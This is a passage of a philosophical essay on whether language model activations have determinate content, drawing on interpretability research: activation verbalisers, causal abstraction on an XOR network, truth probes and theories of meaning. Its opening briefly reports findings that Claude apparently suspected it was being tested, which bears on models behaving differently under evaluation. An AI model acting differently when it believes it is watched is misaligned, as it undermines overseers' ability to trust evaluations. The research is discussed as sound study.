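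Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that Claude suspected it was being tested, though Claude hadn't written this. Such descriptions were more common for tests than for real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that a state that only registered artificial wording or the format of a test would show the same pattern. They are right that these results don't distinguish a belief from such a state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say they have no ground truth for this, because the model's beliefs are unobservable. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says less cautiously that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

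More training doesn't solve the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that as training goes on, descriptions become more useful for predicting what the model will do but also contain more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that long training worsened results on some of its tests for hidden knowledge and fabrication. An interpretationist could reply that the best interpretation would omit any detail that doesn't improve the predictions. But even a verbaliser that made no such errors would probably write "rabbit" for R because its training summaries use that word, and this gives us no independent reason to reject "undetached rabbit part".

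## Does seeing inside a network settle how to read it?

Quine's linguist could only watch and question the speakers. Researchers who study a neural network can also record every activation, and they can delete any part or overwrite a number partway through a computation to see how the output changes. If rival translations survive only because the linguist can't look inside anyone's head, these methods should eliminate the rival readings of a network. A network small enough to check by hand shows how the methods work and how many rival readings they can eliminate.

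### A network that computes exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network computes XOR from the inputs *x* and *y* with three hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output. Unit A is *x* + *y*. Unit B is *x* + *y* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Unit C copies *x*. The output is A − 2B + 0.1C, and any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

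| *x*, *y* | A | B | C | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A *circuit* is a part of a network that connects inputs to outputs. To test one, researchers remove everything else and check whether what remains gives the same answers as the whole network. Without C, the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so A and B form a perfect circuit. Without B, the last output is 2.1, so the last answer is wrong.

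Next, we interpret the units. B is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so we can read it as "both". A has three values. It means "at least one" if we draw a line between 0 and 1, and "both" if we draw it between 1 and 2. The second reading fails because nothing in the circuit would then distinguish the inputs 0, 0 from the inputs 0, 1, which need different answers. So the circuit seems to follow the rule "at least one, but not both".

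So far, these labels only fit the activations that normally occur. An *interchange intervention* tests them by copying an activation from one run of the network into another. We run the network on 1, 1 and save the value of B, which is 1. Then we run it on 0, 1, but replace B's normal value of 0 with the saved 1. The output drops from 1 to −1, so the answer changes from 1 to 0. To make the matching change in the rule, we set "both" to true and leave "at least one" true. "At least one, but not both" is now false, so the rule also gives 0.

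The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests on which the network and the rule agree, which here is 100%. A rule or algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if we can map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables so that matching interventions on the two always have matching effects.

A second rule passes every test. We can describe the hidden units with the numbers M = C − B, N = A − B − C, and B itself. This loses no information, since we can work out A and C from M, N and B. M is 1 only for the inputs 1, 0, and N is 1 only for the inputs 0, 1. The output is 1.1M + N + 0.1B, which is above 0.5 exactly when M or N is 1. If we move values of M and N between runs, the results always fit the rule "*x* without *y*, or *y* without *x*". The network therefore has a state that means "at least one" on one reading and a state that means "*x* without *y*" on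 the other.

### Counting the readings

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for such alternatives systematically. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, and tried every circuit in it. They found 85 perfect circuits and could interpret the units of each as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 readings. They counted readings that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 as the same.

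They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for places where the network might carry it out. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each.

Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more readings. They trained networks on various logic gates and widened the hidden layers from two units to five. The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one reading when they started from circuits, and fewer than 2% did when they started from algorithms.

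The number of workable interpretations fell when one network had to compute several logic gates at once. This gives some support to Dennett's claim that a more versatile device leaves fewer of them. But the fall was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates, and Méloux and colleagues tested at most six.

The totals overstate how much some of these alternatives matter for content, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An aircraft may have two altimeters, but that doesn't make it unclear what either one measures. Méloux and colleagues also found more serious cases, in which different algorithms fit the same network.

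### When any map is allowed

M and N are weighted sums of the activations, so the second reading of the XOR network uses a linear map. Researchers often look for linear maps because trained networks tend to spread information over many units. One method, distributed alignment search, starts with an algorithm and trains a rotation of the activations so that interchange interventions match the algorithm as closely as possible. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map.

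Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction the test becomes trivial. If a network solves a task, then every algorithm that solves the same task passes the interchange test under some map. The proof makes a few further assumptions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is with texts.
- No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer.
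- In every layer, some pattern of activations must lead to each possible output.
- The network must have enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The second and third assumptions explain why the result holds. Because each input produces different activations, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input from the activations and look up the value the algorithm's variable would have. After an intervention, it can look up activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The network's answers then fit the algorithm, but only because the map's builder put the algorithm into it.

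Sutter and colleagues showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with up to 410 million weights, and texts in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% even for models whose weights were still random. Those models couldn't do the task at all, so the score can't show that they were following the algorithm.

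The maps didn't always work. In another experiment, when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on different names, its accuracy was low. On a different task, one of three algorithms scored only about 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they used. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

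The result revives an older dispute about computers. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that on a simple view of computation, almost any object carries out almost any computation. Suppose a program passes through the states 0, 1, 0. A rock also passes through three physical states in three seconds, because its temperature and the positions of its atoms keep changing. We can map the rock's first and third states to 0 and its second to 1, and on this view the rock runs the program. Searle's best-known example was a wall that runs a word processor.

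Chalmers replied that the object's parts must be causally connected in the same way as the program's parts, and that the match must also hold for what would have happened if the program had started differently. This excludes the rock, since our map covers only the states it actually passed through. Interchange interventions test exactly this kind of match, so Sutter's theorem is a harder problem for Chalmers than the rock is. But the theorem is narrower than Putnam's and Searle's claim, because it applies only to a network that already solves the task.

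### Choosing between maps

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so it can easily use information that a linear map extracts. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after full training. Their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, as it should if the test detects something the model has learned.

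However, small networks sometimes encode information in ways that no linear map captures. Before relying on the restriction to linear maps, we would need to know that a network doesn't do this, and a method that assumes linear encoding can't show that. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single reading, because the second reading of the XOR network needs only a linear map, and even a rotation is enough.

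A second proposal is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade one off against the other. Méloux and colleagues raise a similar objection to preferring the smallest circuit. They doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more unit, and in their experiments simplicity didn't pick out a single explanation.

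Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that there are facts about a network for an explanation to get right. A good explanation must match both the network's output and the steps that produce it. This would rule out a lookup table that merely gives the right answers. But it doesn't rule out either reading of the XOR network unless we can say whether the network's steps involve A and B or M and N. The network computes A and B separately, which favours the first reading, but in larger networks single units are often a poor guide to what the network is doing.

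Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept most of the alternatives and ask which of them explain anything. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after a reversible redescription of its activations, such as the change from A, B and C to M, N and B. They are inclined to allow any redescription, however complicated, because each shows how to control the network and what would happen if someone intervened. But they don't think every true statement about implementation is a good explanation.

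They illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One circuit works out whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Another works out whether the first pair matches, but gets the final answer directly from all four pictures. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches, though we can infer this. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes, the second pair must match too.

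With the right redescription, the second circuit therefore implements the first circuit's algorithm. But the matching interventions are awkward. To change only the result for the first pair, we have to replace the rule that produces the final answer, because changing one number isn't enough. Many people would deny that the second circuit really works the same way as the first.

Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about good explanation. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces because she compares each pair and then compares the results. Once she can tell an arrow pointing up from one pointing down, we should expect her to succeed with arrows too. A reading that depends on a contrived map gives us no reason to expect this. They therefore favour readings that help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. By this standard, the map that failed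 on new names is a poor guide to how the Pythia models work.

They also discuss what it takes for a network to make a mistake. Suppose a network treats one pair of different pictures as matching. We can say that it compares pictures and got this pair wrong, or we can write the exception into the algorithm, so that the algorithm fits perfectly and the network made no mistake. The second option is like the always-right reading of Anna, on which she wants to leave her umbrella at home when she is late. To say that the network misrepresented the pair, we have to prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly less well.

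This makes prediction and simplicity part of what determines a network's content, as an interpretationist would expect. Geiger and colleagues also hold that a good explanation suits the goals and background knowledge of the people who use it. An objective interpretationist would therefore have to specify the goal in advance, such as accurate prediction over all possible inputs. Even that goal wouldn't always select one reading, because the XOR network has only four possible inputs and both rules fit all of them.

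Méloux and colleagues mention that researchers could accept several explanations. If researchers want to predict or control a network, it may not matter that another explanation would work equally well. This is reasonable for engineering, but it doesn't settle whether a state of the network means one thing rather than another.

### Alternatives in pretrained language models

Networks that compute one logic gate might be unusually easy to reinterpret, so Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, looked for alternatives in three small pretrained models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights. One question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run in which the model only had to name the main character. All three models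 then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect on any of the questions.

Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, between one and eight neurons were enough to change it. In 17 of these cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This was true of 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident of its original answer, but only 4 of the 13 where it was confident.

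This pattern might suggest that a confident model has a more determinate mechanism, but the evidence is weak. Yavuz chose the dividing line between confident and less confident cases after seeing results from one of the models, and calls the analysis exploratory. A simpler explanation is that when a model barely prefers "Scar", a small push from almost any of the relevant neurons can change its answer, so the two subsets need not contain two complete mechanisms or two different thoughts about lions.

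Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that neurons may strongly affect the answer for reasons that have little to do with content. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals made almost no difference, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model needed these neurons to answer well, but there was no sign that they carried information about Paris in particular.

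Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined how much a circuit depends on the researcher's choices. He used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a task like the one with Juana and Kristi. He tried 15,840 combinations of settings for finding circuits, all taken from published software, and 7,561 gave a usable result. Half of the pairs of circuits had at most about 4% of their connections in common. When he converted each circuit into a short statement about which layers mattered and how many components were involved, the statements differed in 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

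Circuits of a given size still agreed more often than random circuits of that size, so the methods detect something. Méloux and colleagues kept the criteria fixed and found explanations that met them equally well, whereas Mahale varied the criteria, and different criteria may pick out different real features of the same model. We would need a reason to treat one criterion as the right test of what the model is doing. Mahale's study also covers only one model and one task.

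### Algorithms and contents

Even if a network implements several algorithms, its states may not have several rival contents. Suppose one person works out 7 × 8 by adding seven eights and another by doubling 28. They use different methods, but both come to believe that the answer is 56. Similarly, the two readings of the XOR network differ only about the states between the inputs and the output.

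The two rules for XOR may both be true, just as a street address and map coordinates can both be correct for one house. Each rule correctly predicts the effects of the interventions it describes. If both are true, the hidden layer contains a state for "at least one" as well as a state for "*x* without *y*".

In other cases, one algorithm is compatible with several contents. The XOR network could control a light with two switches, where *x* means that the switch by the door is up. It could also compare two votes, where *x* means that the first person voted yes. Geiger and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the inputs and outputs already have contents and asking only what the states in between represent.

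That assumption leaves out most of what we want to know about the pattern R. If "rabbit" in the input already means rabbits, a state the model computes from it may plausibly be about rabbits too. But if we reinterpret the inputs, intermediate states and outputs together, as Putnam did with cats and cherries, all the causal connections stay the same. Even if researchers proved that a model implements exactly one algorithm, they would still have to explain why R stands for rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts.

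The experiments also don't rule out a fact about which reading is right. Interchange interventions are only one test, and current criteria may be too weak. Méloux and colleagues point out that a full causal abstraction would have to account for all of a network's states, or give a causal reason for leaving some out. A test that required this might eliminate many of their readings.

But we already have every weight and activation in the XOR network, so anyone who thinks only one of the two rules is right would have to appeal to something else, such as how the network got its weights or what people use it for.

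### Why inspection may need behaviour

To say that a model *believes* something, we have to identify its attitude as well as what its state represents. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers can't identify the attitude by inspecting activations alone.

The main example is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. In the trial, either attitude could lead her to say the same things. But acceptance depends on what is at stake, so outside it she might refuse to lend the client money. A belief is more stable across situations and responds mainly to evidence.

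Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small classifier trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations differ between true and false statements, but they could differ whether the model believes the true statements or only accepts them for the purpose of answering. The probe might also have picked up a related property, such as whether experts widely believe the statement. Friedman and Duede say that to tell belief from acceptance, we have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes and observe what the model does.

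Someone who trusts inspection could reply that researchers can record the activations while varying the stakes. If the state that the probe detects stays the same when the stakes change, this counts in favour of belief. That seems right, but anyone who replies this way concedes much of Friedman and Duede's point. The activations are informative only because researchers have compared many situations, and the researchers still have to check that the state affects what the model does in each. Friedman and Duede themselves recommend combining inspection with behavioural tests.

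Behavioural tests can therefore help show which attitude a model has. They help less in choosing between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, because they add only the kind of evidence Quine's linguist already had.

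## Can causes, training or function fix content without an interpreter?

Neither inspecting a network nor questioning it has settled whether the pattern R stands for rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Many philosophers of mind would look instead at what causes R, how R came to exist, or which other states it leads to. Their theories explain content by natural relations that hold whether or not anyone interprets the system. If one of these theories is right and gives R exactly one content, there is a fact about what R means that doesn't depend on which interpretation is best.

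### Information

Smoke carries information about fire. In 1981, the American philosopher Fred Dretske (1932–2013) built a theory of content on this relation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that, under his rule, a state carries the information that P only if the probability of P, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1.

R occurs when and only when a text concerns rabbits, so it carries the information that the text concerns rabbits. It doesn't carry the information that there is a rabbit anywhere, because many of the texts are stories. Dretske's rule therefore favours readings on which R is about the text. Even if R did carry information about live rabbits, it would also carry information about undetached rabbit parts.

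Carrying information also isn't enough for content, because too many things carry it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a network's activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. If carrying information were enough, the printed sentence would already represent every linguistic property that the network represents.

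Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, therefore adds two criteria. The network must use the information to perform its task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. She imagines a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the error by saying that the model took "waltzes" for a verb, which makes sense only if some state can represent a noun as a verb. Harding offers her criteria as building blocks for a theory, not a complete one. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. But a theory that gives R a content still has to specify when R is wrong.

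### The disjunction problem

Suppose R occurs 1,000 times, 950 times in texts about rabbits and 50 times in texts about hares. Given R, the probability that the text is about rabbits is 0.95, while the probability that it is about rabbits *or hares* is 1. Dretske's rule requires a probability of 1, so R carries only the information that the text is about rabbits or hares. None of the 50 cases is then a mistake, though we would like to say that the network mistook the hares for rabbits. Whatever else sets R off gets added to its content in the same way, so R can never be wrong. A looser rule, on which a state only has to make something more probable, doesn't help. If 1% of all texts are about hares, R raises the probability of hares from 1% to 5%, so R would carry information about hares too.

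Dretske answered that content depends on the information a state carries by the end of a learning period. If only rabbits set the state off by then, a hare that sets it off later causes an error. Critics object that a hare would have set it off during learning too, if one had turned up. The answer helps even less with a language model, because its training text often mentions hares.

Jerry Fodor proposed a different repair, asymmetric dependence. Zebras cause a person's concept ZEBRA, and so does a mule painted to look like a zebra. But the mule does so only because zebras do, whereas zebras would cause the concept even if painted mules didn't. The concept therefore stands for zebras, and applying it to the mule is a mistake. Similarly, hare texts might cause R only because they resemble rabbit texts. The network could learn to tell the two apart, and R would still respond to rabbit texts.

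Fodor's rule requires the dependence to run in one direction, and we have to establish this without assuming that R means "rabbit". In a network, we could try retraining R to stop responding to texts about rabbits, then check whether it still responds to texts about hares. But the result may depend on how we retrain it. If R learns to ignore the word "rabbit" but not descriptions of long ears, texts about hares will still activate it. If it also stops responding to long ears, they may not. Fodor would have to specify which of these changes counts. His rule also can't determine whether R means rabbits or undetached rabbit parts.

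### The distance problem

Someone sees a rabbit and writes a sentence about it. A program splits the sentence into tokens, which produce R in the network. The network has received only words, so we need a reason to say that R is about the animal at the start of this chain rather than the word "rabbit". People face the same problem, because rabbits affect our thoughts through light and the retina, yet we usually think about the rabbits rather than our retinas.

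Fodor's rule seems to imply that R is about text rather than rabbits. If texts stopped causing R, rabbits would stop causing it too, but if rabbits died out, texts about them would still cause R. Fodor answered the parallel objection about people by saying that no single pattern of stimulation lies between rabbits and the thought of a rabbit, since the patterns vary endlessly and what they have in common is the rabbit.

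Part of this reply applies to language models. Goldstein and Levinstein mention evidence that in Claude 3.5 Haiku the same core features respond to the same concepts in English, French and Chinese. If R behaves like this, it probably doesn't stand for the English word. But texts about rabbits in different languages also have similar continuations, so R could still stand for what is likely to come next.

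Goldstein and Levinstein reply to people who think that a text-only model can't represent the world. They argue that a causal chain runs from cats, through texts about cats, to the model's activations. They add that one thing can represent another without causing it or being caused by it. A barometer reading represents a storm, for example, because a drop in air pressure causes both. These examples make it plausible that R *could* be about rabbits. However, R is also causally connected to the writer's belief, the sentence and the tokens, so causal connection alone doesn't explain why R should be about the rabbit rather than one of these.

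### What the state is for

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander tried to solve both problems with functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier hearts survive and be copied. On their view, a state's content similarly depends on what natural selection or learning favoured it for doing. This allows for mistakes, since a state can fail to do what it is for, just as a heart can.

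The standard difficulty is that one history can support several functions. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and natural selection favoured it because it helped them catch flies. For Neander, the state represents small, dark, moving objects because its function is to respond to them. For Millikan, content depends on what the rest of the animal needs when it uses the state. Snapping at an object feeds the toad only if the object is food, so on her view the state represents food. If a toad snaps at a lead pellet, Millikan counts this as an error and Neander doesn't.

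On Neander's approach, R has the function of responding to certain texts, since only texts reach it. On Millikan's, R's content is what must be true for the later layers to succeed when they use R. If their job is to predict the next token, rabbit words must be likely to appear later in the text. Both approaches limit R's content to the text, unless training gave the network some other job. They also make content depend on history. Many people find this hard to accept, because it implies that a network that got the same weights by chance would have no content, even though it would behave identically.

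### Can training do the work of natural selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein think training can give parts of a network functions, as natural selection does for biological traits. Traits tend to persist if they help an organism survive and reproduce, and weights tend to persist if they reduce prediction error. Mutations are random, whereas training shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error, but they see no reason why this difference should matter to a theory of function. Both processes favour some results over others, so both let us distinguish success from failure. That seems right, but we would still have to show that R helped to reduce the error, because it may be a by-product, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

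It is harder to decide which stage of training counts. Harding points out that pre-training and later tuning have different objectives, so it is unclear what task a state was selected for.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) argues that the tuning matters most. It sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world independently of human interpreters. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and selection or learning must have favoured the state because it carries this information. Text meets the first condition because the people who write it perceive the world and act in it. Preference tuning, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, meets the second because people's rankings depend partly on factual accuracy. The accuracy of an answer about rabbits depends on rabbits, so if tuning preserved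 R because R helped the model answer accurately, R could be about the animals.

They make a weaker claim about pre-training, which they think may be enough to fix content in a few narrow domains. Their main example is a model trained to predict moves in a board game, which may develop states that track the board because tracking it improves the model's predictions.

Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the objection that preference tuning is marginal, since models already do impressive things without it. They reply that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are separate questions. Many simple animals have states with content, and a complex system could produce impressive results without such states.

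Their conditions also imply, surprisingly, that having a camera or a body does not by itself give a system content about the world. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, is a poor candidate for such content because its training rewards only correct matching. SayCan connects a language model to a robot, but nobody retrained the language model on the robot's successes and failures, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. RT-2 is a better candidate because its developers trained it to turn images and instructions into actions that achieve physical goals.

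The people who rank answers can reward only what *seems* accurate to them, which weakens this account. Suppose they prefer the true answer 95% of the time and a plausible falsehood the other 5%. Tuning then favours states that track what they will approve of, which brings back the disjunction problem. We could reply that the developers wanted true answers, but then R's content would depend on the developers' purposes, just as the content of the drinks machine's states depends on its owner's purposes. RT-2 avoids this particular difficulty if its training measures whether the robot moved the object.

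Another doubt is whether success in training is success for the model itself. *Does anything matter to an LLM?* suggests that meaning requires an agent with interests of its own. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a later summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, points out that people also tune the internal states of an ordinary automatic controller to guide successful behaviour, and that in both cases a human judges the success. The objection isn't decisive, because a result can be selected for whether or not it matters to the system. Natural selection shaped toads' eyes without anyone caring about the outcome. But anyone who holds that selected functions fix content then has to accept that quite simple devices have states with content.

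### Role in inference

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, look for content in the relations between a system's internal states. We can imagine postage stamps that are made of glass, are too small to see, or exist only online. Something is a stamp roughly because you pay for it to have a letter delivered, so the concept depends on others such as "payment", "letter" and "delivery". Similarly, a symbol means "and" only if it combines with symbols for "true" and "false" in the right way. They conclude that a model has part of the concept of a stamp once it has learned how stamps, letters and delivery are connected. In their view, what a word refers to is only one aspect of its role, and some words don't need a referent.

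By this rule, R stands for rabbits rather than the word "rabbit" if it leads to conclusions about fur and burrows rather than spelling. The rule also counts against reading R as "undetached rabbit part" if R plays its role without drawing on states for parts and attachment.

This is an advantage over the other theories, but it assumes we already know which states stand for parts, attachment and fur. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of representations could be coherent, so something else must connect one of them to our world. Quine's shifted cities illustrate the problem, since shifting every word together leaves all the inferences the same. A resemblance between how a model's states are arranged and how things in the world are arranged might connect them, but several sets of things can share one arrangement.

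If every connection contributes to content, R would change its meaning whenever the network learned a new fact about rabbits, and two networks would hardly ever share a concept. Piantadosi and Hill think that concepts grow gradually. When people discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, for example, they enriched a concept they already had. This is plausible, but it requires some way to tell which connections a concept can gain or lose without becoming a different concept.

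### Probes for truth

Attempts to find states inside models that mark statements as true show how hard it is to apply any of these rules. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a method that needs no labelled examples. They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe to give the two versions scores *p* and *q*. Training lowers (*p* + *q* − 1)² + min(*p*, *q*)², which favours scores that add to 1, with one near 0 and the other near 1. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. On average, the probes were about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers.

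In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on simple statements labelled true or false, such as which country a city is in. They found that a weighted sum of the activations often separated true statements from false ones, and that probes trained on one topic often worked on another.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), tested Burns's method and another probe, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. Probes trained on affirmative statements generalised poorly to negated ones. This is partly a test of inferential role, because a state that means "true" should respond correctly when "not" is added to a sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann also objected more generally that Burns's formula rewards any property that belongs to exactly one of the two answers. Truth is such a property, but being commonly believed comes close, and so may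 other properties that go along with truth. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues soon showed that even adding irrelevant words to the questions could mislead the method, because the probes learned to detect those words.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the failures with negation by finding two directions in the activations. In a simplified version, one number, T, is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second number, A, is 1 if the statement pairs the right names and −1 if it doesn't, whether or not it contains "not".

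| Statement | T | A | T + 2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 | 1 |

A probe that learned T + 2A would be right about every affirmative statement and wrong about every negated one. Bürger and colleagues trained probes on both kinds of statement, and those probes generalised much better.

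Later results are mixed. Yuntai Bao and colleagues (2025) found consistent truth directions in some models but not others, with stronger results in more capable models, particularly for negation. Patrick Haller and colleagues (2025) found that a model's internal states differ less between true and false statements when typos and rewording make the statements less like its training text. This is some evidence that the states partly track how familiar an assertion looks. But a model might also fail to process the meaning of a garbled sentence, and so not mark it as true.

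### What an intervention adds

Even a very accurate probe may detect information that the model never uses. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a small model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But the activations might have recorded only the moves, and the probes might have learned to compute the board from them.

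Researchers therefore changed the activations that seemed to represent a square. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, which showed that it was using these states. Similarly, when Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along the truth direction, the model tended to treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Stefan Schouten and colleagues (2025) shifted the activations for a premise, which affected how the model marked a statement that followed from it. They also found that irrelevant context changed the probes' results.

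Like steering, these interventions show that a state affects what the model does. They don't show whether the state means "true" or "widely asserted", because strengthening a state with either meaning could lead the model to answer "true". To tell which it means, we would have to see which property the state follows when the two differ, as they do for popular misconceptions. On a theory of selected function, we would also have to know whether training rewarded the truth in such cases.

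Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that newer methods, which find features without labels, partly remove the worry that a probe has found something the model doesn't use. Farquhar's result is a reason for caution, since Burns's method didn't use labels either.

### How do we choose a theory?

Philosophers usually test a theory of content on cases where they already agree what the content is. For example, they would doubt a theory that implied that people think about their retinas whenever they see a rabbit. They don't agree on what R is about, so we can't reject a theory merely because it implies that R is about text.

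Coelho Mollo and Millière now allow that networks may need a substantially different theory of content than animals do, and that the contents of networks may not match human concepts. They still think a good theory should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain errors, identify which states carry content, and help predict the effects of interventions. These are standards of good explanation, much like the ones an objective interpretationist uses to rank interpretations.

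It doesn't follow that the contents themselves depend on interpretation. Chemists used standards of good explanation to conclude that water is H<sub>2</sub>O, but water had been H<sub>2</sub>O all along. A defender of selected functions can say the same about content if functions turn out to explain most of what we wanted content to explain.

Causes, training and function may not fix content without an interpreter. What pre-training selected R for might explain how the model continues a text, the effects of later tuning might explain why its answers about rabbits are accurate, and R's role in inference might explain which conclusions it draws. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open that there may be no determinate fact about how our existing concepts of the mind apply to language models. "Represents" might then be like "jade", a name people gave to two different minerals. The minerals differ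 whatever we call them, but we couldn't use their chemistry to decide which should keep the name if only one could.

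## Does shared structure across networks single out one translation?

The theories based on cause, training and function compare a network with the world. We could also compare networks with each other. If two separately trained networks arrange their states in the same pattern, the pattern might show which state of one translates which state of the other, without anyone having to choose a translation manual.

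### Meaning as position

In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that closeness between a network's activations captures similarity of meaning. A network with fifty hidden units turns each input into fifty numbers, which we can treat as a point in a fifty-dimensional space. In a suitable network, the point for "rabbit" is near the point for "hare" and further from the point for "carrot". On this theory, known as state-space semantics, a concept's content depends on where its point is.

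Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this gives us no way to compare two networks. We can compare positions only within one space, and two spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing. But sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. They concluded that two people would never share a concept on this account, because no two brains have the same neurons and connections.

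By 1998, Churchland no longer relied on the dimensions. He now held that a point gets its content partly from its position relative to the other meaningful points and partly from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. For evidence that networks can share relative positions, he turned to Laakso and Cottrell's *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), which presented a way to measure this similarity.

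They record each network's activations for the same inputs, calculate the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. Calvo Garzon's doctoral thesis, *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* (Glasgow, 1999), repeats a small example of theirs. One network has a single hidden unit and represents three things, A, B and C, as 0, 50 and 100. Another has two hidden units and represents them as (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0).

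| Pair | Distance in network 1 | Distance in network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 50 | 58 |

The correlation is about 0.91, where 1 would mean the two lists rise and fall exactly in step. It doesn't matter that the networks have different numbers of units, or that one uses larger numbers.

Laakso and Cottrell tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded measurements of light in several ways, including as 12 decimal numbers and as 96 binary digits. The correlations between networks trained on three of the encodings were all above 0.8. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks that shared an encoding had an average correlation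 of 0.934.

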